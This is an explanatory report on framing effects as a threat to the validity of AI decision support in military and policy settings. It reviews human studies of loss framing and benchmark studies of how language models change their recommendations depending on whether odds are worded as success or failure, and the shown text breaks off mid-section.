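# Framing effects as a threat to the validity of high-stakes AI decision support

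## What framing effects are and why they matter for AI advice

A framing effect is a change in a judgement or choice caused by how a situation is described, when the relevant facts stay the same. Psychologists have documented such effects in people since the early 1980s, in choices about money, medical treatment and public policy. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also show them. This has become a practical concern as armed forces and governments try out advisory systems. An advisory system consists of a language model and its instructions, documents and tools. It assesses a situation or recommends action to a human, who then decides.

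Suppose fighting has reached the edge of a capital city, and a staff officer asks an advisory system whether to fly the embassy's people out tonight. The planners put the chance of success at 80%. The officer might type, "There is an 80% chance that the airlift will succeed. What should we do?" A colleague might type, "There is a 20% chance that the airlift will not succeed. What should we do?" An equivalent reframing changes the wording of a question but keeps every fact relevant to the decision. The colleague's version is an equivalent reframing of the officer's because either figure can be worked out from the other.

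If the model recommends flying in reply to the officer and hedges in reply to the colleague, the commander will find the inconsistency hard to detect. The commander sees only one recommendation, probably with plausible reasons, and nothing in it shows that another drafter would have got a different one. The commander assumes the advice rests on the planners' estimate and the stakes, when it also rests partly on the drafter's habits of phrasing.

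In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) put pairs of this form to seven models. The recommendation changed between yes, no and uncertain in 32.4% of the matched sets. The questions were about health, money, careers and legal disputes, so the figure does not carry over directly to an airlift, but the wording of the pairs was the same.

### The disease problem

In the standard demonstration of framing effects in people, Tversky and Kahneman (1981, *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*) asked students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a programme with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group,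 72% chose the sure option.

Another group of 155 read the same cover story, but with the options described in terms of deaths. Under the sure programme, 400 people would die. Under the gamble, there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% took the sure option, although it was the same one the first group had been offered, since saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

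Later work has confirmed the effect, usually at a smaller size. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a pooled analysis of more than 40 studies built like the disease problem, in which 63% of people chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 percentage points compared with 50 in the original. A survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found a somewhat stronger effect, about 0.6 on a standard scale, which Kühberger translates into the difference between a 36% and a 64% success rate.

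Part of the effect may come from what each description leaves out. The "saved" version of the sure option omits the 400 who die, and the "die" version omits the 200 who live. *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, a *Psychological Science* paper covering 81 variants of the task, attributes some of the effect to this mismatch. Kühberger also describes an experiment in which the framing effect disappeared when the sure option stated both outcomes, 200 saved and 400 dead.

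The students' choices violate description invariance, the requirement that equivalent descriptions of a problem lead to the same choice. Researchers still dispute whether every violation is irrational. Language models show the same basic pattern. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) gave six models this type of choice between a sure option and a gamble, with no further information. The models chose the sure option 27 to 79 percentage points less often when the outcomes were worded as losses than when they were worded as gains.

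### Why the preference switches

Both programmes in the disease problem save 200 lives on average, so a decision-maker who cared only about the expected number of survivors would be indifferent between them. Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, allows a person to prefer either the certain option or the gamble, because the value they place on saving 600 lives need not be three times the value they place on saving 200. But the theory does not allow that preference to reverse when the outcomes stay the same.

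Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's own account, allows for framing effects because it holds that people weigh gains and losses from a reference point rather than final states of the world. The reference point is a state that people treat as neutral, and the description of a problem can set it. "200 people will be saved" can lead people to compare the outcome with everyone dying, so survivors count as gains, while "400 people will die" can lead them to compare it with nobody dying, so deaths count as losses.

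Two further assumptions give the theory its shape. Sensitivity falls with distance from the reference point, so the step from a $10 gain to a $20 gain feels larger than the step from $110 to $120. Losses also weigh more than gains of equal size. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, fitted a formula with both properties:

- for a gain of x, v(x) = x^0.88
- for a loss of x, v(x) = −2.25 × |x|^0.88

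Here v is the subjective value of the outcome. To score a gamble, multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add the results. (The full theory first converts each probability into a decision weight. The table below leaves that step out.)

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 106 | 1/3 × 600^0.88 ≈ 93 | Sure option |
| Deaths | −2.25 × 400^0.88 ≈ −439 | 2/3 × (−2.25 × 600^0.88) ≈ −418 | Gamble |

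The switch comes from the exponent. Because 0.88 is below one, saving 600 people is worth less than three times as much as saving 200, so a one-in-three chance of saving 600 is worth less than saving 200 for certain. For the same reason, 600 deaths are less than one and a half times as bad as 400, so a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths looks better than 400 deaths for certain. The factor of 2.25, which measures loss aversion, doesn't affect which option scores higher here, because it multiplies both options in the bottom row. Kühberger cites a newer average estimate of 1.955, which changes the two scores but not their order. Loss aversion matters when a single choice mixes gains with losses, as in a bet on a coin toss.

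These numbers illustrate a mechanism and do not measure how anyone values lives. Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students between sums of money. Including the decision weights does not restore invariance. With the values fitted in 1992, the gamble scores about 94 in the top row and −353 in the bottom one, so the preference still switches, by a wider margin under losses. A more serious gap, which Kühberger stresses, is that the theory does not explain why some people do not follow the pattern. More than a quarter of the students who saw the "saved" wording chose the gamble.

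In a real crisis, decision-makers judge gains and losses without a questionnaire to set their reference point. Kuehnhanss, Heyndels and Hilken (2015), in *Choice in politics*, note that political actors often use the status quo as their reference point but may use a goal instead. A government that has promised to retake a province by spring can see the present front line as a loss, even if the line has not moved. The paper also draws on earlier work in international relations for the prediction that leaders become more willing to take risks to turn around a military campaign they see as going badly. A staff officer who writes "we have lost a third of the bridgehead" describes the same situation as one who writes "we still hold two thirds", but the two reports may set different reference points for the reader.

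### Kinds of frame

A frame here is the way a decision problem is described, as distinct from the facts, options and odds it contains. Tversky and Kahneman use "decision frame" to mean the decision-maker's conception of the options and outcomes. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) separates such frames in thought from frames in communication, which are the words and emphasis a speaker chooses. The second sense is the useful one for an advisory system because a tester can read and alter a prompt.

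In *All Frames Are Not Created Equal*, Levin, Schneider and Gaeth (1998) argued that findings on framing looked contradictory because experimenters had used one name for several different tasks. In one of these, risky-choice framing, people choose between a sure option and a gamble, and the outcomes of both are described either as gains or as losses. The disease problem is an example. In a military version, a commander might have thirty aircraft at a base under threat of missile attack. The commander can fly ten out now or wait for a tanker, which gives a one-in-three chance of getting all thirty out and a two-in-three chance of getting none out. Staff can describe the first option as saving ten aircraft or as losing twenty.

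Attribute framing describes a single feature of an option in positive or negative terms. For example, a missile defence system can be described as stopping 90% of incoming missiles or letting 10% through. This involves no choice between a gamble and a sure thing, so prospect theory's explanation does not apply. According to Kühberger, many researchers instead favour the explanation that a positive or negative label brings to mind associations of the same kind. The airlift question is also an example of attribute framing, since the wording changes only how the prompt presents the operation's odds.

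Loss wording in a risky choice usually makes people more willing to gamble, whereas loss wording of an attribute usually makes the option look worse. If the option is itself a risky operation, describing it by its failure rate may therefore push advice towards caution, while describing the alternatives as losses may push advice towards the operation. It is therefore not safe to generalize that loss framing makes advice more aggressive, or that it makes advice more cautious. Levin and colleagues also identified goal framing, which stresses either the benefits of acting or the disadvantages of not acting. Its effects in people are small and often absent in the meta-analyses that Kühberger reviews.

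Framings also differ in how much they change besides the wording. Equivalent reframing changes nothing that bears on the decision, as with the airlift's 80% and 20%. Emphasis framing changes which true facts or values a description stresses, without adding or removing any facts. For example, two briefs on the same border clash could contain identical paragraphs, but one could open with the government's duty to an ally and the other with the civilians living near the crossing. Both considerations are relevant, and a reader who gives more weight to whichever comes first has not misread anything. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) reports that about nine in ten frames in political communication experiments were emphasis frames, so much of that research does not test description invariance.

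A fact-adding change gives the model new information. If the officer correctly adds that the airfield will close at 04:00, the model's recommendation may rightly change, because advice that ignored a real deadline would be worse. The requirement that advice change when a decision-relevant fact changes is called responsiveness.

It is not always clear whether two wordings differ only in framing or also in content. At the start of the Gulf War, Druckman recounts, a majority of Americans favoured the use of "military force" while a majority also preferred not "to engage in combat". These answers can be consistent, because force could mean air strikes alone, whereas combat suggests soldiers under fire. Druckman accepts such pairs as equivalent only where someone can clearly establish that the two wordings mean the same thing. Tests of language models raise the same difficulty. *The Nuclear Decision-Making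 Benchmark* (2026), which measures how models answer nuclear crisis questions, includes experiments that add phrases about an existential threat to otherwise identical prompts. Such a phrase gives the model new information unless the scenario already establishes that the state's survival is at risk, in which case it only adds emphasis.

Brugman notes that a speaker's choice between logically equivalent statements may reveal the speaker's own view. For example, a colleague who writes "20% chance of not succeeding" rather than "80% chance of succeeding" may well have doubts about the airlift.

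### What makes advice valid

A language model writes its advice one token, or short piece of text, at a time. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the prompt and the text so far, then the software picks one, adds it and repeats. Because the prompt's exact wording affects these probabilities, framing can change the recommendation. Most systems also pick tokens partly at random, a process called sampling, so the same prompt can produce different advice on different runs. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens.

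In testing theory, validity concerns whether the evidence supports the claim someone draws from it. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) applies the term to AI because developers and commentators often make broad claims from narrow tests, such as that a model can reason in general. *Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI brief for policymakers, puts the idea as plain questions about what someone is claiming, what they tested, and what evidence connects the two.

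A recommendation such as "Fly tonight" is a claim that, given the facts and the user's aims, flying tonight is the better choice. It is valid to the extent that it reflects those facts and aims. If replacing a success rate with the matching failure rate changes the recommendation, the wording has influenced it, even though the wording is neither a fact nor one of the user's aims.

Resistance to framing is different from accuracy, which concerns whether statements match the world. A model can correctly report that an 80% chance of success leaves a 20% chance of failure and still change its recommendation depending on which figure comes first. The outcome doesn't show whether the advice was sound either, because at these odds an airlift will fail one time in five even when the advice to fly was sound.

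Advice can be repeatable without being valid. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth, 2024) reports an experiment in which five models of that period advised a president during a fictional crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The researchers chose this setting because the US military had reportedly begun similar trials. They drew 20 answers to the same prompt and scored how far each pair differed in meaning. All five models gave answers that differed in substance, and some pairs of recommended actions had almost nothing in common. The researchers then set the temperature to zero, which removes the deliberate randomness in sampling, and reworded the prompt while keeping its meaning. For most of the models, rewording could change the advice more than sampling had.

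Setting the temperature to zero does not remove framing effects. A model that said yes to every success-worded question and no to every failure-worded one, run after run, would be perfectly repeatable, but its advice would still depend on the drafter's phrasing. Zero temperature also does not guarantee repeatability. Zhang and colleagues used it throughout, and three of their models still gave different recommendations in about 7% of comparisons between reruns of the same prompt. A tester has to judge any difference between frames against this same-frame disagreement.

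In most crises nobody knows the right answer when the advice arrives, and often nobody ever will, so validity is hard to check directly. Inconsistent answers can still reveal an error. In an analogy from Tversky and Kahneman, a traveller who sees two mountain peaks change places in apparent height as the road turns can conclude that some of those impressions are wrong, without a map and without knowing which peak is taller. Similarly, a tester who gets "fly" from one wording and "do not fly" from an equivalent wording knows that at least one answer doesn't fit the facts and aims, unless the choice was so close that either would do. Framing still matters in close calls if a wording tilts them the same way every time, because the advice then depends on the wording.

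Although a framing effect is evidence against a system's advice, Zhang and colleagues caution that stable advice can still be bad. For example, a system that recommended the airlift at any odds, from 80% down to 2%, would pass every test of equivalent rewording.

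## How loss framing affects officers, intelligence staff and politicians

Much of the evidence that loss wording makes people gamble comes from studies of students. The people who would act on an advisory system's recommendation are officers, analysts and ministers, who have training, experience and responsibilities that students lack. If these professionals are not swayed by a change of wording, they may catch a recommendation that depends on one, but if they react as students do, human review is a weaker safeguard than it appears.

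### Intelligence agents, accountants and policy staff

Reyna, Chick and colleagues (2014), in *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, gave intelligence agents, college students and post-college adults 30 risky-choice problems, worded as gains and as losses. The agents showed a larger framing effect than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The post-college adults, chosen to resemble the students, were generally about as biased as the students and less so than the agents. The agents' confidence matters because people who feel sure of an answer have little reason to reread the question.

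Accountants work with numbers all day, which might make them resistant to framing. Reyna, Roue and colleagues (2025), in *High in Numeracy, High in Reflection, but Still Irrationally Biased*, tested 648 students and 259 certified public accountants who had practised for an average of 11 years. Each person answered one disease problem and one business problem, one with gain wording and the other with loss wording. The instructions stressed that every number was exact, which makes it harder to argue that participants read "200 saved" as "at least 200 saved".

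The accountants gambled more often than the students under both wordings, but loss wording shifted both groups' choices by almost the same amount. Working in their own field did not help the accountants either. The framing effect was slightly smaller for the business problem than for the disease problem, but this was equally true of the students.

Kuehnhanss and colleagues used problems closer to those governments face. They recruited 127 students and professionals online, about 6% of whom were public officials. Participants chose between a sure option and a gamble in three economic decisions: financial aid to an EU member state, an agreement on imports of industrial materials, and the liberalisation of an industry, which would cause job losses. The table shows the results beside the pooled figures for problems like the original disease problem.

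| Study | Participants and problem | Chose gamble, gain wording | Chose gamble, loss wording | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kühberger's pooled figures | Mixed samples, disease-type problems | 37% | 59% | 22 |
| Reyna and colleagues | Students, disease and business | 30% | 65% | 35 |
| Reyna and colleagues | Accountants, disease and business | 42% | 78% | 36 |
| Kuehnhanss and colleagues | Students and professionals, bailout | 25% | 65% | 40 |
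| Kuehnhanss and colleagues | Students and professionals, trade | 30% | 49% | 19 |
| Kuehnhanss and colleagues | Students and professionals, employment | 22% | 48% | 26 |

Loss wording reversed the majority's preference only in the bailout problem. In the other two policy problems, it turned a strong preference for the sure option into an even split.

Kuehnhanss and colleagues also compared the 59 people who had both work experience and at least five years of university study with the other 68. The framing effect was larger in the first group for the bailout problem (52 points against 28) and the trade problem (36 against 4), but smaller for the employment problem (11 against 39). Groups this small give unstable estimates. In regressions that included age, education and work experience, only the frame consistently affected choices across the three problems.

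The evidence suggests a slightly weaker effect for elected politicians. In *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, Linde and Vis (2017) gave Dutch members of parliament standard gambles with incentives, along with hypothetical political scenarios. The politicians departed from expected utility theory in the direction prospect theory predicts, but somewhat less than other people do. The study tested prospect theory broadly, including how people weigh probabilities, so it is less direct evidence about rewording than the accountants' choices are.

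### Officers deciding on an airstrike

Officers' choices about money may not predict their choices about force. In *Risk, decision frames, and experience*, Thomas (1982) surveyed about 300 army officers and found them more willing to take risks in combat decisions than in financial ones. Occupation may matter too. In *Choice under risk*, people whose jobs exposed them to health and safety risks showed the usual pattern of avoiding gambles under gain wording and taking them under loss wording, while white-collar workers did the opposite. The accountants, also white-collar workers, nevertheless showed the usual pattern, so occupation alone does not predict how people respond to framing.

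In *When Do Their Casualties Count?*, Roblyer (2009) tested officers on a decision much closer to their work. The 187 participants in his first experiment were majors, lieutenant colonels, colonels and defence civilians, who averaged about 15 years of service. They read about a counter-insurgency campaign and an urgent request for an airstrike. Roblyer varied whether American forces were winning or losing, whether the target was two enemy leaders or two ordinary insurgents, and whether 5 or 30 civilians were likely to die. Each participant then supported or rejected the strike.

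Support for the strike was 70% when the targets were enemy leaders and about 55% when they were ordinary insurgents. It fell from 72% to 54% when the expected civilian deaths rose from 5 to 30. Whether participants read that their side was winning or losing the war made no clear difference overall. It seemed to matter in the hardest dilemma, where the strike would hit enemy leaders but probably kill 30 civilians. In that case, 75% of those who read that their side was losing supported the strike, compared with 54% of those who read that it was winning.

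Roblyer reports this gap as highly significant, but it comes from a sample of 56 people. A simple comparison of 75% with 54% in two groups of about 28 gives a p-value of roughly 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a second experiment, 180 new volunteers considered the same dilemma, and there was almost no gap. On a scale from −10 to +10, average support was 5.3 among those who were losing and 5.0 among those who were winning.

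Roblyer also found signs of the opposite effect. In the second experiment, when the strike would kill only two ordinary insurgents and probably 30 civilians, 25% of the losing group supported it, compared with 38% of the winning group. Each group had about 20 people, so the difference is roughly three people. Neither result is strong enough to show whether losing makes officers more or less willing to accept civilian deaths.

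There is better evidence for an effect early in the decision. In the first experiment, participants rated how far they leaned towards attacking after each piece of information, on a scale from −100 to +100. After learning how the war was going but before learning the target, those who were losing averaged 64 and those who were winning averaged 27. Most of this gap closed once they read the description of the target. The early gap appeared again in the second experiment. A frame may therefore set an initial leaning that concrete facts later outweigh.

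The experiment may understate how much winning or losing a real war affects decisions, so this result offers little reassurance. Participants read about the state of the campaign once, then went through 12 more screens before deciding. Only 78% correctly recalled whether their side had been winning or losing. Roblyer notes that commanders in an actual conflict live with that knowledge constantly.

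In Roblyer's comparison, losing the war is a fact about the situation as well as a frame, so the versions being compared are not equivalent. A commander whose forces are losing may have a sound reason to place more value on killing two enemy leaders. The experiments cannot distinguish the effect of such a reason from a change in willingness to take risks.

### Deciding on someone else's behalf

A staff officer who recommends an action usually advises on risks that other people will bear. Some psychologists expect this distance to help, because other people's losses may arouse less emotion and leave more room for analysis. Mayiwar (2025), in *(Almost) No Evidence of Self–Other Differences in Risk Preferences and Cognitive Processing*, tested the idea in four preregistered experiments, meaning that he recorded the hypotheses and the planned analysis in advance. The 1,337 participants were all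 in Norway:

- 271 financial advisers at a trade union, who chose between pension investments
- 237 employees of a local government organisation, most of them leaders, who faced a decision about layoffs
- 239 hospital employees, again mostly leaders, who also faced layoffs
- 590 employees and leaders from many organisations, who faced a salary negotiation

In each experiment, some participants made decisions for themselves, while others decided for a client or colleague. Everyone saw both the gain and the loss wording, in random order, and rated their preference from 1 (strongly for the safe option) to 9 (strongly for the risky one).

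Loss wording raised the average rating in all four experiments by 0.3 to 0.4 of a point, or 0.15 to 0.18 standard deviations. This is less than a third of the effect in the 49-country survey that Kühberger cites. The averages stayed below 5 under both wordings, so participants still leaned towards the safe option. Showing people both versions may have shrunk the effect, since some would notice the similarity and try to answer consistently. Mayiwar's Bayesian analysis, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was inconclusive for each experiment alone, so the agreement among the four is stronger evidence than any single result.

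Deciding for another person made no consistent difference to risk-taking or to the framing effect. The financial advisers reported relying less on intuition when they chose for a client, but the framing effect was, if anything, larger in those choices than in choices for themselves. Chance could explain that difference. The first three experiments were too small to rule out a modest benefit from deciding for someone else, but they don't support the assumption that advisers weigh losses neutrally because the losses are someone else's.

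### Prospect theory in international crises

These experiments used hypothetical choices with stated odds. In a crisis, leaders rarely know the odds and often argue about what the options are. Scholars of international relations therefore turn to historical records. They try to identify a leader's reference point and whether the leader thought the present fell short of it. They then rank the options by risk and check whether a leader who faced losses chose a riskier one.

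Vis and Kuijpers (2018), in *Prospect theory and foreign policy decision-making*, argue that such work should define risk as uncertainty about the outcome. By that definition, a less aggressive option can be the riskier one. A government that withdraws its troops in the hope of a settlement may be taking a larger risk than one that keeps them in place.

In *Prospect Theory and Civil–Military Conflict*, Winger (2017) uses the theory to explain why American officials disagreed about how to respond to a crisis in Korea. On 18 August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers during work to trim a poplar tree in the Joint Security Area at Panmunjom, on the border between the two Koreas. Winger traces the disagreement to the different responsibilities of civilian and military authorities, which gave them different frames of reference for the same event.

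The military authorities judged the incident by conditions on the Korean peninsula, where they saw an armistice that was still holding and that a retaliatory strike would put at risk. Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, saw a global test of American resolve. Saigon had fallen the year before, and in his view a weak response would have confirmed a loss that was already under way. The commanders favoured restraint and Kissinger pressed for retaliation, as prospect theory would predict if the commanders were protecting an acceptable position and Kissinger was trying to recover a lost one. Three days after the killings, American and South Korean troops cut the tree down, backed by a large show of force, but did not attack North Korea.

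The case fits the theory, but it also fits simpler explanations. Commanders with troops in range of North Korean artillery had good reason to fear escalation, whatever their reference point. Kissinger was responsible for alliances elsewhere that the commanders could largely ignore. Each side stressed real considerations, so the dispute resembles emphasis framing more than the disease problem.

A more general objection is that scholars usually know what a leader did before they try to identify the leader's reference point. Because Kissinger wanted retaliation, a scholar may infer that he felt he was losing. Had he urged caution, the scholar could have searched the same archive for signs that he was satisfied with the status quo. Since the explanation could fit either choice, the one he made does not test it. The theory does little to prevent this problem because, as Kuehnhanss and colleagues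 note, researchers still dispute whether people hold several reference points at once and whether those points are uncertain.

Researchers can fix the rule for choosing a reference point beforehand, for instance by always using the status quo. This prevents them from picking a convenient one, but it misdescribes leaders who judge themselves against a goal. Researchers can also measure reference points directly. Linde and Vis's experiment suggested that the politicians' reference point depended more on votes than on policy. Ministers may therefore see a sensible compromise as a loss if it would lose them support at the next election.

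Researchers can also apply one measure of loss to many cases. *Prospect Theory Goes to War* analysed how long twentieth-century battles lasted and found that losses made a side more willing to keep fighting, up to a point. A change in a side's own position also affected the decision to stop more than its position relative to the opponent did, as one would expect if commanders judge by departures from a reference point. Roblyer studied daily records of the second Intifada from September 2000 to December 2006. He used the deadliness and location of attacks on Israelis as a sign of whether Israeli officials saw themselves as losing, and measured their response by the number of Palestinians killed in Israeli operations. He found the effect of losing that his theory predicted.

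Both studies avoid choosing a reference point to suit each decision, but they do not isolate framing, because losses in battle and deadly attacks change the military situation as well as how leaders perceive it. Evidence about wording alone is rarer outside the laboratory. Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite Bütler and Maréchal (2007), who found equivalent framing effects among voters in a Swiss referendum. Those voters were making a real choice but not managing a crisis.

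Vis and Kuijpers point out that studies of foreign policy typically ignore prospect theory's claim that people give small probabilities too much weight. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a 5% chance of a loss is weighted as if it were about 11%. Suppose a commander must either accept the certain loss of 30 soldiers or run a 5% chance of losing 600. The average loss is 30 either way, but the certain loss scores about −45 and the gamble about −70. The theory therefore predicts that the commander will avoid the gamble, although both options are losses.

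Foreign policy often involves unlikely disasters, so we cannot safely predict that leaders facing losses will always take risks. The review chapter *Prospect Theory and Political Decision-Making* likewise calls for much more care in specifying when the theory applies. The historical work makes it plausible that setbacks lead some governments to gamble, but it does not establish that rewording a brief would have changed any particular decision.

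### Expertise, accountability and group discussion

Expertise does not reliably reduce the framing effect. An earlier meta-analysis of 136 studies by Kühberger, which Kuehnhanss and colleagues cite, suggested that experts are susceptible but perhaps less so than students. The results for the Dutch politicians fit that pattern, but those for the accountants and intelligence agents do not.

Careful thinking does not clearly protect people from framing effects either. Reyna and colleagues gave their participants the cognitive reflection test, three short puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Among students who solved none of them, loss wording raised the share choosing the gamble from 34% to 52%. Among those who solved all three, it raised the share from 25% to 68%. The framing effect appeared among accountants at every score level, but its size did not rise or fall steadily with their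 scores.

One explanation comes from fuzzy-trace theory, which guided both this study and the one on intelligence agents. According to the theory, people store both the exact numbers in a problem and its gist, or basic meaning, and experienced decision-makers rely mainly on the gist. Under gain wording, the gist of the disease problem is a choice between saving some people and possibly saving none, which favours the sure option. Under loss wording, it is a choice between some people dying and possibly nobody dying, which favours the gamble. The exact numbers favour neither option because both have the same average outcome.

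Reyna and colleagues point to experiments in which the framing effect often disappeared when researchers deleted the part of the gamble where nobody is saved. Prospect theory gives that part a value of zero, so deleting it should make no difference. If the gist explanation is right, experts show framing effects because they rely more on meaning and context, a habit that usually serves them well. The researchers who studied intelligence agents, quoted in The Psychologist, said this greater reliance improves experts' overall performance but has "predictable pitfalls".

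The case for accountability rests more on theory. Mayiwar cites Philip Tetlock's argument that people who expect to justify a decision often resist common biases better. Mayiwar's own experiments do not test this, because they asked people to decide for others but did not require them to defend their choices. Accountability could also strengthen framing effects. Mayiwar cites research by Dorison and Heller (2022) in which people trusted decision-makers more, and rated them as more effective leaders, when those decision-makers were sensitive to framing, so an official who wants approval may have little incentive to be consistent.

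Group discussion might help if one member restated the problem differently. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on how groups handle tendencies that can favour conflict, including risk-taking under losses and reactive devaluation, the habit of thinking less of a proposal because an adversary made it. Carly Wayne, one of the researchers, told the Harvard Gazette, however, that groups may be just as likely as individuals to take foreign policy in a more hawkish direction (*Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call*, 2022). Joshua Kertzer applied the findings to the war in Ukraine, suggesting that Vladimir Putin might accept more military risk because the invasion had gone worse than he expected, and that group deliberation was unlikely to reduce that willingness.

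## How loss framing changes model recommendations

In experiments, loss wording often shifts a model's advice. Models tend to advise against an action when the prompt gives its chance of failure, and to recommend more risk when the prompt describes the user's side as losing. Human reviewers may not notice these shifts because they respond to loss wording themselves.

### Success rates and failure rates

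The main evidence on failure rates comes from FRAMEBENCH-HPS, the set of test prompts Zhang and colleagues used to get the 32.4% figure they reported. Each of its 240 scenarios describes a person deciding whether to take one serious step, such as starting treatment for a chronic condition or putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. GPT-5 drafted 288 candidate scenarios, and the researchers kept and refined 60 in each of four fields (health, finance, education and careers, and legal and consumer rights). Two annotators checked that all versions of a scenario posed the same decision.

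Each scenario appears with a 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% chance of success, and in three wordings. For the startup scenario at 60%, the gain wording gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive financial outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. The neutral wording puts "the estimated probability of a positive outcome" at 60%. Zhang and colleagues treat comparisons with the neutral wording as secondary because it also names the good outcome.

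Seven models answered all 2,880 prompts at temperature zero, with each prompt in a separate conversation. They had to give a recommendation (yes, no or uncertain), a brief explanation, and scores from 1 to 5 for the action's risk, their own confidence and "actionability", meaning how strongly the answer supported a concrete course of action.

The researchers counted a category change whenever the gain and loss answers fell into different categories (yes, no or uncertain). They found 2,153 category changes among 6,644 complete sets of answers (32.4%). Only 42 of these changes (0.63% of all sets) were direct reversals, in which one answer was yes and the other was no. In the other 98.1% of category changes, one of the two answers was "uncertain".

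When loss wording changed the model's answer, the new answer was usually less favorable to the action. In 1,301 sets, the answer went from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and in another 681 it went from "yes" to "uncertain". Together these make up 92% of all category changes. Only 129 of the changes involving "uncertain" went the other way.

Where hesitation has consequences, framing can affect a decision by shifting a model's answer to "uncertain", even without reversing it. If the airfield closes at 04:00, for example, an "uncertain" at midnight can keep the aircraft on the ground just as a "no" would. A test that counted only direct reversals would miss these shifts and make the models look almost immune to framing.

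The models differed widely:

| Model | Category change | Direct reversal | Rise in risk score under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.3% | 1.98% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 33.4% | 1.47% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 0.21% | 0.14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 29.2% | 0.21% | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 23.4% | 0.43% | 0.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22.8% | 0.00% | 0.20 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 21.6% | 0.11% | 0.12 |

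GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, raises the average, and the other six models average about 27%. Greater capability did not reliably reduce the effect, since GPT-5 changed its recommendation more often than GPT-4.1-mini. The risk scores are also a poor guide to the recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, rated the actions only slightly riskier under loss wording but changed category in about a third of cases.

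Loss wording raised the risk score most when success was least likely. The average rise was 0.54 points at a 20% chance of success, 0.29 at 40%, 0.21 at 60% and 0.11 at 80%. The size of the stated failure figure may partly explain this, since the loss wording gives an 80% chance of failure in the first case and only 20% in the last.

The models' confidence changed in a similar way. At a 20% chance of success, loss wording raised it by 0.79 points on average, and at 80% it lowered it slightly. Loss wording may turn a hedged answer into a firm "no" when the odds are bad and a "yes" into a hedged answer when they are good, which would explain both shifts. If so, the drafter's wording would most affect plans that are unlikely to succeed, such as a rescue that planners expect to fail four times in five.

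Three annotators rated 140 pairs of responses to test whether the shift was visible in the text of the answers. They did not know which model had written each response or which wording had prompted it. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated how risky the action sounded at an average of 3.51 in the loss-frame answers and 3.24 in the gain-frame answers. They also found the loss-frame answers more directive (3.55 against 3.23), but not clearly more certain in tone. The annotators agreed only moderately, so the averages are more reliable than any single rating. The averages suggest that a commander who received the failure-worded version would read advice that was both firmer and more cautious.

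### Framing against ordinary variation

Zhang and colleagues ran each prompt once in the main experiment, so some of the 32.4% could be same-frame disagreement, where a model gives different answers to the same prompt. To measure this, they ran every prompt three times on three of the models, using 32 scenarios they had rewritten by hand in a conversational style. Answers to the same prompt disagreed in 7.1% of comparisons, while answers to the gain and loss versions disagreed in 34.3%. The difference, about 27 percentage points, is the excess framing effect.

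On these scenarios, recommendations changed category in 36.8% of matched pairs with the original templates and 34.2% with the conversational rewrites, a difference that chance could explain. When the prompt stated the probabilities of both success and failure, the rate fell to 6.7%, which suggests that much of the framing effect depends on leaving one of them out.

The models again differed widely, so the pooled average is little help to an organisation choosing between them. With conversational prompts, GPT-4o-mini changed its recommendation in 56.5% of matched pairs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 32.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 14.1%.

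These prompts were also very short. The startup prompt leaves out how much the user can afford to lose and what happens to the money if the company fails, so the model has little information besides the sentence that gives the probability. A staff paper with ten pages of supporting detail might weaken the framing effect, but the benchmark cannot show whether it would.

### Advice from a losing position

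Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, gave five models choices among three options, framed as either gains or losses. In the gain version, the options were a certain gain of 0.5 points, a 50% chance of 1 point, and a 25% chance of 2 points. All three are worth 0.5 points on average, so Payne attributes any difference between the gain and loss versions to framing.

The five models were GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 without extended thinking, and Claude Sonnet 4 with it. Two of them, o3 and Claude with extended thinking, are reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Each model answered each version of each scenario 25 times.

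In the border dispute, the model leads State A, and troops from State B have moved into a frontier region that State A claims. The model can negotiate for half the region, match the deployment with equivalent forces, or escalate to a full military operation. Across the five models, MATCH made up 74.8% of valid answers to the loss version and 32.5% of those to the gain version. All the other answers were NEGOTIATE.

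The models moved from talks to a proportionate show of force but rarely went further. In the three geopolitical scenarios that Payne wrote in English, they chose ESCALATE once in 720 valid answers.

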